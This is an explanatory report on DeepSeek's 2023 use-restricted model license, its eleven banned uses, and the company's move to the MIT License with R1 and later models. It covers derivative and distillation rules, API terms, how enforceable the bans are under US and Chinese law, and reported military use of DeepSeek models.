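# DeepSeek's Use-Restricted Model License and the MIT License for R1

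## What did DeepSeek's 2023 license allow and forbid?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company, active since 2023, that publishes language models for anyone to download. In 2023 and 2024, it released its main models under its own license, the DeepSeek License Agreement (below, the DeepSeek License). This license let people use the models for free, even commercially, but banned eleven kinds of use, including any military use. In January 2025, the company released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 under the MIT License, a standard software license with no such bans. It also used the MIT License for its later main language models.

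### Weights, code and two kinds of license

Users mainly download the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how a neural network processes its inputs (Foster, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, 2025). Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and retrain it without going through the developer. A model whose weights anyone may download is usually called an "open-weight model", even if its training data and code stay private.

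Running a model's weights requires program code, and developers often license the two separately. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* that a developer who worries about misuse can restrict the model and still leave the code open. DeepSeek did this with its V3 model in December 2024, releasing the code under the MIT License and the weights under the DeepSeek License. As a result, "MIT" appears on the pages of models whose weights had different terms. For example, NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-coder-6.7b-instruct* page lists both the MIT License and DeepSeek's model agreement as governing terms for one of DeepSeek's coding models.

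MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licenses. They allow any use and require little more than keeping the copyright notice. A responsible AI license (RAIL) also grants rights to a model but forbids a list of uses, and anyone who passes the model on must include that list. OpenRAIL, the type most relevant here, has no other limits on use, so it can't restrict a model to research. Even an OpenRAIL license is not open source under the Open Source Definition, the standard test for software, because the definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor.

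McDuff and colleagues date the idea of such licenses to 2018. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued for them on the grounds that companies' ethical guidelines have no outside enforcement and legislation comes slowly. Developers who fear misuse may hold work back, as OpenAI did when it first published only a small version of its language model GPT-2. But owners of intellectual property can already set conditions on its use, so a license could turn a guideline into an obligation. To show how, they rewrote a principle against spreading lies and propaganda, from the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI, as a clause that binds the licensee. As a cautionary example, they cited the license for JSON, a common data format, which requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil", though most users can persuade themselves that they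 are not doing evil.

DeepSeek released its license as RAILs were becoming more common. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Of these, 24 percent used a RAIL, up from 1 percent in September 2022. Only Apache 2.0 was more common, though RAILs ranked fourth by downloads.

### The text DeepSeek started from

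DeepSeek's license also followed an earlier text. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, wrote a first RAIL in May 2022 for its multilingual language model BLOOM. On 18 August, BigScience (2022) issued a general version, Open RAIL-M, with thirteen forbidden uses. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) followed four days later, adapting the license for image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It has eleven forbidden uses because it omits BigScience's bans on impersonating people without consent and on posting machine-generated content without disclosing that a machine made it.

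DeepSeek's text descends from the image-generator branch, as its preamble shows. CompVis' license opens with a sentence about how generative models could change the way "artists, among other individuals" benefit from AI. DeepSeek's license has the same sentence without mentioning artists, and BigScience's has no such sentence. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), a November revision, has the same preamble as CompVis' text, and DeepSeek's drafters may have worked from it instead. Where DeepSeek's license differs from CompVis' August version, it is therefore not always certain that DeepSeek made the change.

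Borrowing of this kind was normal. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers about their choice of license, and one said their team lacked the expertise and resources for licensing.

### What DeepSeek granted and what it kept

Version 1.0 of DeepSeek's license is dated 23 October 2023 (DeepSeek, 2023). Section 2 grants a worldwide, perpetual, royalty-free and "irrevocable" copyright license to reproduce, display, sublicense and distribute the model and its derivatives. The license is free for businesses of any size. According to Foster's summary, Meta's license for its Llama models was free only for those with under 700 million users, and Alibaba's for Qwen1.5 only for those with under 100 million.

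The copyright grant is "irrevocable" but also "subject to the terms and conditions of this License", and these phrases suggest different outcomes if a user breaks a term. No clause ends the copyright grant on breach. Under section 3, anyone who sues alleging that the model infringes a patent loses their patent license on the day they file. The patent grant is also narrower than the copyright grant, covering only patent claims that DeepSeek can license and that its own contribution necessarily infringes.

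Sections 9 to 11 put the risks on the user. DeepSeek gives no warranty and accepts almost no liability, which is standard. Section 9 is less standard and has no counterpart in CompVis' text. In it, DeepSeek warns that the model may contain personal information and other people's protected works, and makes each user responsible for having a lawful basis to process them.

In section 7, DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that violates the license, although it has no remote access to a copy running on someone else's server. CompVis and BigScience had also reserved the right to update the model remotely or modify its output, and had required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. DeepSeek's license omits these additional terms.

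DeepSeek also added Section 14, which places the agreement under Chinese law and gives the courts where its Hangzhou company is domiciled exclusive jurisdiction over any dispute, including disputes with users abroad. BigScience and CompVis specified neither a governing law nor a court in their licenses.

### Passing the bans on

DeepSeek copied Sections 4 and 5, which set the terms for sharing and using the model, almost word for word. Anyone may share the model, changed or unchanged, or host it for others, on four conditions. They must include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs the next person's use, and give notice of them (4a). They must also provide a copy of the license, mark any files they have changed, and keep the existing copyright notices. Section 5 also says they must require their own users to obey the restrictions.

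Suppose a startup trains a DeepSeek model further on legal documents and sells online access to a law firm. This counts as distribution under the license, which defines the term to include offering the model as a hosted service. The startup's contract with the firm must contain all eleven bans. If the firm then offers its clients a chatbot built on the service, it must bind them to the same bans.

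Everything else is up to the startup. It can charge money, and under 4e it can choose its own terms for its modified version as long as it keeps the bans. BigScience's explanatory page for the parent text, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, confirms that a derivative can use any type of license that includes the use restrictions. This resembles copyleft in open source software, which requires anyone who reuses code to offer the result on the same terms, except that here only the bans have to carry over.

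Large hosts did pass terms along in some form. Tencent Cloud's *Open Source License Statement* (2025) tells customers that any use of the DeepSeek models must strictly comply with DeepSeek's code and model licenses, and links to both.

### Outputs and derivatives

In section 6, DeepSeek claims no rights to the model's output, "except as set forth herein", and holds the user accountable for it. The bans also cover outputs, so someone who has the model draft a harassing letter and then sends it themselves has still broken the license.

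The words "except as set forth herein" matter most to people who train models. The license's definition of "Derivatives of the Model" includes obvious cases, such as a version that someone has trained further, but also any other model created by transferring patterns from the original's weights, internal activations or output "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly to the Model". The definition specifically includes distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or internal signals of another, and training on synthetic data generated by the DeepSeek model. A company could thus build a chatbot from scratch without using DeepSeek's weights, train it on a million answers from a DeepSeek model, and still have to impose the same eleven bans on its users.

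Foster's summary of the DeepSeek-V2 license says that models trained on DeepSeek-V2's outputs become derivatives under the same license. That fits the typical case but is slightly too broad, because the definition covers only models meant to perform "similarly" to the original. A spam filter trained on a few thousand sample emails from a DeepSeek model does one narrow job and is not meant to behave like the original, so it is arguably not a derivative. It is unclear how close an imitation must come to count as performing "similarly".

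This was generous compared with its competitors' terms. According to Foster's survey, the Llama and Qwen1.5 licenses forbade any use of the models' outputs to train other language models. DeepSeek allowed it with conditions, and Google's terms for its Gemma models were similar. The definition came word for word from BigScience's Open RAIL-M.

### The eleven forbidden uses

The bans are in Attachment A, at the end of the license. Seven match CompVis' list exactly, two are rewordings and two are new.

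| Forbidden use, in plain words | Compared with CompVis | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any applicable national or international law, or infringing anyone's lawful rights and interests | Reworded; the part on rights and interests is new | Depends on the country |
| Military use "in any way" | New | Clear at the core, open at the edges |
| Exploiting or harming minors, or trying to | Same | Clear |
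| Making or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others | Same | Fairly clear; needs both falsity and intent |
| Making or spreading "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements" | New | Vague |
| Making or spreading personally identifiable information without due authorization or for "unreasonable use" | Reworded; the older ban covered only information that could harm someone | Half vague |
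| Defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing others | Same | "Disparaging" could cover a harsh review |
| Fully automated decisions that hurt a person's legal rights or create or change a binding obligation | Same | Precise, and wider than it looks |
| Discriminating against or harming people because of their social behavior or personality, known or predicted | Same | Fairly clear; a harmful effect is enough, without intent |
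| Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or mental condition, to distort someone's behavior in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm | Same | Precise, with several conditions to meet |
| Discriminating on the basis of legally protected characteristics | Same | Depends on the country |

The ban on automated decisions is precisely worded but broad. Its first half seems meant to protect people such as those refused a loan by a machine, but its second half covers any fully automated decision that creates a binding obligation. That includes an online shop's chatbot accepting orders unattended. The ban would not apply if a person approved each order.

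The ban on "inappropriate content," by contrast, is unclear. DeepSeek did not define the term or name a regulator, and the wording could mean either that regulations determine what is inappropriate or that the ban applies only as far as regulations require. Because Chinese law governs the agreement, the "applicable" rules could naturally be China's, but they could just as well be those where the user lives. A careful company outside China would have struggled to tell whether the license allowed political satire.

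Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, had already made a more general complaint about the parent license. He wrote that developers who choose it want something between perfect control over users' morals and the complete freedom of MIT terms, and asked where between the two. DeepSeek's version is worse than the original on this point, because its two vaguest phrases, "inappropriate content" and "unreasonable use", are not in CompVis' list.

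The military ban is the bluntest item on the list, since it covers the whole field and makes no exception for defensive, medical or clerical work. When McDuff and colleagues summarized the clauses of seven other responsible AI licenses, they sorted the military ones by narrower activities: deploying weapons, building or improving them, and military surveillance. Meta's use policy for Llama 2, like DeepSeek's license, names military applications in general. Read literally, DeepSeek's ban stops an army hospital from summarizing patient notes with the model, an army payroll office from drafting emails with it, and an air force from using it to find security holes in its own network. The license does not define "military", so two lawyers could easily disagree about whether a civilian university may use the model on a grant from a defense ministry.

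DeepSeek's list omits two of CompVis' bans, one on giving medical advice or interpreting medical results and one on producing information for use in the justice system, law enforcement, immigration or asylum. This made its terms looser for hospitals and police forces. A detective who used a model to summarize a case file would have broken CompVis' license but not DeepSeek's, unless one of the general bans, such as the one on discrimination, applied. The preamble gives no reason for these omissions or for the military ban.

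### Which models carried the license

DeepSeek Coder, a family of programming models, came first. DeepSeek opened the repository for the 33-billion-parameter version on 1 November 2023 and uploaded the license file four days later. Ollama's *deepseek-coder* page, which offers the same model for download, reproduces the heading of version 1.0 of the license, dated October. The general-purpose DeepSeek LLM, with 67 billion parameters, followed on 29 November, when DeepSeek tagged it "License: deepseek" on Hugging Face.

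DeepSeek licensed its 2024 models in the same way. For V2, released in May, it put the code under MIT and the weights under its model license, and stated that the series supports commercial use. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek-Coder* entry also lists the DeepSeek License for Coder-V2. V2.5 has the same "deepseek" tag as the 67-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek uploaded the license file for V2.5 on 5 September. The tag does not specify a license version, but the earlier Coder and the later V3 both use version 1.0, so the terms were very probably the same throughout.

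DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 with the license in a file named LICENSE-MODEL. The terms depend on the version of V3, because DeepSeek released an improved one under the MIT License the following March, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reported. DeepSeek used the December version, which carried all eleven bans, as the base for R1.

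## What changed when R1 came out under the MIT License?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 25 days after V3. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of written steps before it answers, and DeepSeek rated it on par with OpenAI's o1. In its English notice, DeepSeek (2025) put the code and models under the MIT License and told readers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" The notice also said that developers who pay to query the model on DeepSeek's servers through its application programming interface (API) could now use the answers to fine-tune and distill other models. That permission is part of a contract separate from the MIT License, because API customers never receive the weights.

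DeepSeek explained the change in a longer release note, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. It wrote that it had based its earlier license on industry practice, but that experience had shown that "non-standard open-source licenses may increase the cognitive burden on developers". It would now use the MIT License for all its repositories, including model weights. DeepSeek presented both changes as a way to encourage the open-source community and the industry around it.

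The use restrictions burdened companies building on V3, which had to read an unfamiliar license, decide what "inappropriate content" meant and write eleven bans into their customer contracts. But DeepSeek did not mention the bans in its note. It advertised that the MIT License puts no restrictions on commercial use and requires no application, both of which were already true of the DeepSeek License. Users gained more from the removal of the use restrictions, and DeepSeek did not explain whether it had come to think these useless, too burdensome or wrong. It may have wanted faster adoption, which fits its remark about industry, or it may have doubted that it could enforce the bans, though nothing in the note supports this second explanation.

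### What the MIT License requires and leaves out

The MIT License is under 200 words long. It lets anyone who obtains a copy of the software use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it, free of charge and "without restriction". The only condition is that every copy or "substantial portion" must include the copyright notice and the permission text. The rest is a disclaimer of warranty and liability.

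Most of the DeepSeek License has no counterpart in the MIT License, which does not ban particular uses or require licensees to pass such bans on. It also does not define derivatives, require changed files to be marked, or reserve a right to restrict use remotely. Because it names no governing law or court, the ordinary rules of jurisdiction would determine where a dispute is heard, and disputes would no longer go automatically to Hangzhou.

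Users lost the express patent grant in the DeepSeek License, because the MIT License does not mention patents. If DeepSeek held a patent covering their use of R1, they would have to argue that the MIT License's permission to "use" and "sell" the software implies a patent license.

By releasing R1 under the MIT License, DeepSeek gave up its own claim against users who break the law with the model, which it could otherwise have brought for breaking the license's use restrictions. Public law is the same under either license. Fraud committed with R1 is still illegal, and a company that extracts personal data from the model still has to obey data protection law.

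The MIT License is a software license that covers "software and associated documentation files" and doesn't mention weights or outputs. DeepSeek filled most of this gap on R1's model card, the page that describes the model to people downloading it. There, DeepSeek puts the weights under the MIT License and expressly allows commercial use, modification, and distillation to train other language models.

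### The same product under both licenses

Suppose a software firm downloads a DeepSeek model to its own servers and fine-tunes it on aircraft maintenance manuals. The firm then uses the fine-tuned model's answers to train a smaller model that mechanics can run on a laptop, and sells the smaller model to a defense contractor.

If the firm starts from the December 2024 version of V3, it may fine-tune the model and train the smaller one, but both resulting models count as derivatives under the DeepSeek License. The firm must therefore write the eleven bans into the sales contract and meet the license's other conditions for sharing.

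The firm can still sell to a defense contractor, because the license restricts military use but does not exclude any type of customer. The contractor could use the model to service the civilian airliners it also builds. If it uses the model on fighter jets, it breaks its contract with the firm. If the firm had fighter jets in mind when it fine-tuned V3, the firm has probably broken DeepSeek's license too, which bans military use "in any way".

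If the firm starts from R1, it can do all of this without adding any bans to the contract, and the contractor can use the model on fighter jets. The firm must keep the MIT notice with any copy of the fine-tuned R1. It probably doesn't need the notice for the smaller model, because a model trained only on R1's answers contains no substantial portion of R1. The firm may add its own restrictions, and export controls apply regardless of what the license allows.

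| Step | V3 of December 2024, DeepSeek License | R1, MIT License |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model | Allowed; the bans carry over | Allowed |
| Train a smaller model on its answers | Allowed; the bans carry over if it is meant to perform similarly | Allowed |
| Sell the smaller model to a defense contractor | Allowed if the contract includes the bans | Allowed; no bans needed |
| Contractor uses it for military work | Forbidden | Allowed |

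### Which weights changed terms

R1 was under the MIT License from the start, although DeepSeek's notice that it "is now MIT licensed" could suggest that it previously had other terms. DeepSeek uploaded R1's license file on the day of release, and the file's history on Hugging Face shows no earlier version. The change was that DeepSeek offered its next model on new terms. People who had downloaded older models did not receive new licenses for them that day.

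Only DeepSeek could have released R1 this way. It trained R1 from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. If an outside lab had trained the same reasoning model, the model would have been a derivative under the DeepSeek License, and the lab could not have published it under MIT without the use restrictions. DeepSeek could do so because a license binds the people who receive a work, and the owner can still offer that work, or a new one built from it, on other terms.

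From January to March 2025, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had different licenses, although they were the same size and shared a base model. Anyone who wanted a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose license didn't ban military use could choose R1, but had to accept a reasoning model.

The V3 line also moved to the MIT License on 24 March, when DeepSeek uploaded an improved version called V3-0324. The programmer Willison (2025) noticed the same day that the license was new for V3, although DeepSeek had left the introductory file empty. DeepSeek (2025) confirmed the change a day later, announcing that its models were now under MIT "just like DeepSeek-R1!"

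The original V3 kept its old license. In March 2025, the history of its license file showed no changes since the upload on 26 December 2024. In June 2026, DeepSeek's description of V3, as mirrored on the Chinese code-hosting site GitLink, still listed use of the Base and Chat models as subject to the older license. As of 30 June 2026, Tencent's *开源软件信息* (2026), a notice of the open-source software in its financial cloud, lists V3 under the DeepSeek License, which it reprints in full, and R1 and V3-0324 under MIT. In June 2026, DeepSeek's card for Prover-V1.5, an earlier model for mathematical proofs, also still pointed to the restricted license.

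DeepSeek said its repositories would "uniformly adopt" MIT, but it left the original V3's license file in place for at least 17 months afterwards. A company still running the original V3 could argue that the statement also applied to the older weights. However, it would be relying on a press release that conflicts with the license file, so downloading V3-0324 is safer.

### Exceptions and later models

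DeepSeek also departed from its plan with some new models. A week after R1, it released Janus-Pro, which can interpret and generate images. DeepSeek put the code under MIT and the weights under the old license. The model card is confusing because its labels include both "license: mit" and "license_name: deepseek", and only the text further down separates code from weights. DeepSeek built Janus-Pro on its older DeepSeek LLM models, and the card links to their license files, so the developers may have carried over the old terms. They had no legal need to, since DeepSeek owned those models too.

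Prover-V2's restricted license is harder to explain as a leftover from earlier releases. DeepSeek released the model, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check, on 30 April 2025, five weeks after V3-0324. It made no announcement, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek Prover V2* (2025). Use of both sizes is "subject to the Model License", DeepSeek's usual name for the restricted license. DeepSeek trained both R1 and the larger Prover-V2 from V3-Base, but their licenses allow a military laboratory to use only R1.

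DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a later mathematics model built on a version of V3.2, under Apache 2.0 instead of MIT. Apache 2.0 is also permissive but, unlike MIT, includes an express patent grant.

DeepSeek has been more consistent with its main language models. The table combines release dates from DeepSeek (2026) with the license terms for each model's weights, and includes the side models for comparison.

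| Release | Model | License for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | DeepSeek License |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | MIT |
| Late January 2025 | Janus-Pro (images) | DeepSeek License |
| 25 March 2025 | V3-0324 | MIT |
| 30 April 2025 | Prover-V2 (proofs) | DeepSeek License |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | MIT |
| Late 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 (proofs) | Apache 2.0 |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | MIT |
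| 24 April 2026 | V4 preview | MIT |
| 10 September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | No license given in the release list; MIT likely if the weights are public |

DeepSeek licenses both the repository and the weights of V3.1-Terminus, the September 2025 revision of V3.1, under MIT, according to its model card. The evidence for V4 concerns Flash, the smaller of the two preview models. NVIDIA lists MIT as the license for its compressed copy of V4-Flash, and DeepSeek uses MIT for a later version, V4-Flash-0731.

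### The distilled models

DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, and their licenses are more complicated than the MIT label suggests. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on 800,000 samples prepared with R1. Each one therefore contains another company's weights, altered by DeepSeek's training.

The Qwen-based models range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the original Qwen models were under Apache 2.0. Combining that license with MIT causes little trouble, since both are permissive. Anyone who redistributes the combined work should keep the notices each license requires.

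The Llama-based models have 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta's licenses for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 cover the originals. DeepSeek could put its own contribution under MIT but could not waive Meta's conditions. R1's model card mentions the original licenses. On the separate page for the 70-billion-parameter version, however, DeepSeek applied only the label "mit", so a developer who filters Hugging Face by license would find the model and might not check for other terms. NVIDIA was more careful with the 8-billion-parameter version, listing both the MIT License and the Llama 3.1 license and adding the credit "Built with Llama".

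If the firm in the example uses one of these Llama-based models to make its laptop version, it must check Meta's terms before selling to a defense contractor, even though everything DeepSeek added is free of use restrictions.

### What DeepSeek still forbids on its own servers

People who use DeepSeek through its app or API agree to terms of service, which the MIT License does not replace. Before R1, the API terms were in one respect stricter than the license for the weights. The version in force in December 2024, last updated in May (DeepSeek, 2024), forbade developers to use the service to build competing products, unless the law ruled out such a restriction. It did not mention distillation. It clearly forbade training a rival chatbot on the service's answers, but a company that distilled a narrow tool for its own staff could argue that it wasn't competing with anyone.

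As a result, a developer who ran V3 on rented hardware could train a competing model on its answers, as long as that model's users accepted the eleven bans, but a developer who bought the same answers through DeepSeek's API could not.

DeepSeek (2025) updated its API terms on the day it released R1. The 27 March 2026 version of its general terms, which cover both the app and the API, transfers any rights DeepSeek has in the outputs to the customer and lists "training other models (such as model distillation)" among the permitted uses (DeepSeek, 2026). The customer must act legally and follow the rest of the terms. Unlike the DeepSeek License, the clause does not require the customer to impose DeepSeek's rules on people who later use the new model.

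The terms still forbid copying "any content of the Services" with robots or other automatic tools, which leaves some doubt about distillation because it normally involves collecting thousands of answers automatically. A customer who does this through the paid API can point to the express permission and DeepSeek's public announcement of it, and so has a stronger case than someone who scrapes the free app.

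The rest of the terms restrict users in more ways than the bans on the old weights did:

- Users may not generate sexually explicit, hateful or "vulgar" content, or content that may "embarrass or upset" someone.
- They may not create chatbots that pose as minors, or that impersonate real people without their consent or a clear label.
- When they publish outputs, they must check them for accuracy and disclose that an AI generated them.
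- A person must review any output that someone uses for important decisions about people, such as those on credit, jobs, housing or medical care.
- Users may not resell the service without permission.

The general terms of 2026 forbid "dangerous purposes" that may seriously harm health, society or the economy, but do not mention military use. This ban would cover some military work but is unlikely to cover administrative tasks such as an army's payroll. API customers must also accept the separate API terms, which take precedence if the two conflict. The 2024 version of the API terms banned "high-risk activities that may cause physical damage", with "military and warfare" as the first example. That ban was narrower than the one in the DeepSeek License because it applied only to activities that might cause physical damage.

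The firm in the example would therefore have the most freedom if it ran R1 on its own servers. If it bought R1's answers through the API, it could still train and sell its smaller model, but it would have to obey DeepSeek's terms. DeepSeek also reserves the right to monitor how customers use the service and to close their accounts. It has the technical means to do both, which it lacks when customers run downloaded weights.

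## Could DeepSeek have enforced its use restrictions?

To stop someone from breaking one of the eleven bans, DeepSeek would have needed a legal right against that person, evidence of what they were doing, and a reason to sue. The legal right is uncertain, partly because it may depend on whether anyone can own a model's weights.

### Copyright in the weights

Software licenses usually rest on copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so the owner can attach conditions to its permission and sue anyone who copies the program without meeting them, even someone who never agreed to the license. In US law, however, the owner can sue for infringement only over terms that limit the copyright permission itself. Other terms are promises that the owner can enforce only under contract law.

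Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers can't use US copyright to enforce use restrictions on AI models because it probably doesn't cover weights. One reason is that the US Copyright Office protects a work only if a human had creative control over it. It generally refuses to register images that a machine made from a written prompt, which it compares to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Developers' control over weights is similarly indirect, since they choose the data and the training method but the training process sets the billions of individual numbers. The other reason is that copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights amount to a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

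Courts do protect compiled software, which is also a long string of numbers that nobody typed. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original. They also consider two fallbacks for developers:

- A developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. But developers scraped most of that data from other people, many of whom are suing AI companies, and the claim would support those suits.
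- A developer could rely on copyright in the code that runs the model. But users can switch to other code that does the same job, and DeepSeek had already released V3's code under the MIT License.

This is only a prediction, because the law is not settled. A developer that selects its data by hand and repeatedly corrects the model's behavior could claim more authorship than someone who types a prompt. DeepSeek's choice of Chinese law does not avoid the problem, because copyright is territorial. If an American company copies the weights in the United States, US law determines whether there is a copyright to infringe.

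### Contract claims in the United States

Without copyright, DeepSeek would have to enforce the license as a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. US courts readily enforce terms that users must click to accept, but are less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a website. Meta and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, require a click before users can download some models from their official pages. But as Henderson and Lemley point out, people regularly re-upload models with the license changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to the original license.

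DeepSeek tried to close this gap by requiring each user to bind the next to the same restrictions. But if the defense contractor in the earlier example used its V3-based model on fighter jets, it would break a promise to the software firm, not to DeepSeek, and the firm would have to sue its own customer. If the firm left the restrictions out of the sales contract, DeepSeek could pursue the firm, but the contractor would have broken no promise.

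Even a claim against the firm could fail because of preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Contract law is state law, and US courts disagree about how far the rule reaches:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, so contract claims usually survive.
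- In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius, which said Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court saw the claim as an attempt to control copying.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a case about scraped social media posts, a California judge objected to a company using mass standard terms to build a "private copyright system".

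Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to be more enforceable than bans on competition, because a rule about someone's purpose is less like copyright than a rule about copying. They think narrow, specific terms have a better chance than vague ones. By that test, DeepSeek's ban on exploiting minors looks fairly strong and its ban on "inappropriate content" weak. The military ban concerns purpose, which helps, but the words "in any way" make it very broad. The term extending the bans to models trained on DeepSeek's outputs may be the most vulnerable, since it restricts what people make from material in which DeepSeek otherwise claims no rights.

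DeepSeek would also have trouble proving damages. It gave the model away, so a user who broke a ban would not deprive it of a fee. It would probably want a court order to stop the use rather than damages.

### What Chinese courts have decided

A court in Hangzhou, where the license sends disputes, would apply Chinese law and have no reason to consider US preemption. Chinese courts have experience with open-source licenses. OpenAtom's *Global FOSS-related Judicial Cases*, an index of rulings, lists a 2021 Guangzhou case and a later Supreme People's Court case, both of which dealt with the nature of GPLv3, a copyleft software license.

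In *Digital Heaven v. YouZi*, described in CMS's *China's courts pass controversial rulings on open-source licensing*, the court ruled that the GPL did not cover three software plug-ins because there was no GPL file in their folders or the program's main folder. If a court took the same approach to a copy of V3 that someone had uploaded without its license file, DeepSeek could have trouble relying on the license.

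Unlike GPLv3, which ends the rights of a user who violates it, the DeepSeek License has no clause that ends its copyright grant on breach. A Chinese court could therefore accept the license as a binding contract and still find that a user who broke it had not infringed copyright.

The leading Chinese case on model weights concerns a selfie filter on the video app Douyin. The filter, introduced in June 2020, turns faces into comic-book characters using a model that Douyin trained on artists' drawings. A rival app, B612, launched a similar filter seven weeks later. The court compared the two models and found their structure and internal data nearly identical, and B612's operator could not show that it had developed its model independently. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* reports that on 31 March 2025 the appeals court upheld Douyin's win under the Anti-Unfair Competition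 Law but not under copyright law.

The award was 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, according to *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of technology cases from a Beijing Communist Party office. The collection describes the judgment as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters. The Supreme People's Court has since given this kind of protection more weight. China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* reports that the court included a case on model weights among the examples it publishes to keep lower courts consistent.

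Douyin won against a competitor that had copied its work. That ruling would help DeepSeek against a rival but probably not against an army hospital that uses V3 to summarize patient notes, because the hospital does not compete with DeepSeek. The Beijing collection also cautions against stretching the law's general clause to cover every new technology.

The same collection describes a dispute over speech recordings that is closer to DeepSeek's situation, because the owner had published the material under an open license. A Beijing company had collected 1,505 hours of spoken Mandarin and released 200 of them. A Shanghai company offered those 200 hours for download on its own site and argued that it had followed the license's rules on attribution and non-commercial use. The court found that the dataset was not original enough for copyright and, once published, was no longer a trade secret. It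 still ruled against the Shanghai company for unfair competition, and treated compliance with the open license as an important factor in judging business ethics. It awarded 100,000 yuan in damages and 2,300 yuan in costs, and the appeals court agreed.

DeepSeek could use this reasoning against a company that sold access to V3 without passing on the bans, even if nobody owns a copyright in the weights. It would still need a contract to act against users who are not competitors. If it won against a company abroad, it would have to persuade a court in that country to recognize the judgment.

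### Finding out about a breach

DeepSeek reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but a downloaded model sends no reports to its developer. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can cut off a user's access. In January 2024, OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a US presidential candidate. OpenAI did not have to go to court, because the chatbot depended on its service.

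McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) say in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that tools for tracking whether users obey such licenses are "severely lacking". Several of them helped develop responsible AI licenses, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Open-source developers look for violations with automated code scans, manual reviews and reports from the public. A scan can show that a product contains restricted code, but is less able to show how people use the product.

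McDuff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, which are hidden patterns that identify a model or its descendants, and watermarks, which are detectable signals in a model's output. Either might help DeepSeek show that the defense contractor's model came from V3, but neither would show whether a mechanic had used it on an airliner or a fighter jet. DeepSeek would also have to get hold of the model or its outputs first, which is unlikely if the contractor runs it on a closed network. DeepSeek would therefore depend on leaks, journalists or the user's own publications.

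### Why developers have not sued

Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that they knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, although there were clear violations. People had widely used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and its license bans harassment in the same words as DeepSeek's, but its developers did not sue. When the San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators over such images in 2024, the case relied on public law.

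Meta came closest to enforcement in 2023, when it sent takedown requests to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model. It was trying to control who had the model rather than how they used it, and it gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains why AI companies haven't sued to enforce their terms, since many of these companies are very large. They point instead to the weak legal case and to a conflict of interest. AI companies train on text scraped from websites, some of which forbid scraping in their terms. If a developer persuaded a court that its own terms were binding, those websites could use the ruling against it.

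Suing over its own license would have been especially awkward for DeepSeek, because it would have had to argue that an AI company's terms deserve strict enforcement. After it released R1, critics accused it of training on OpenAI's outputs, and a US Federal Trade Commissioner said it had competed unfairly by violating OpenAI's policies.

### Evidence of military use

The military ban is the easiest one to check against public records, because armies publish tenders. In October 2025, Reuters reported on its review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records from China. It found a dozen tenders that year from entities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also described several specific projects:

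- The state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle in February 2025 that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously and was "powered by DeepSeek".
- Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours.
- Beihang University filed a patent that uses DeepSeek to help swarms of drones make decisions about targets.

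Reuters could not verify the Xi'an researchers' claims or establish whether all the products existed. It asked DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defense ministry about military uses of their AI, and none replied.

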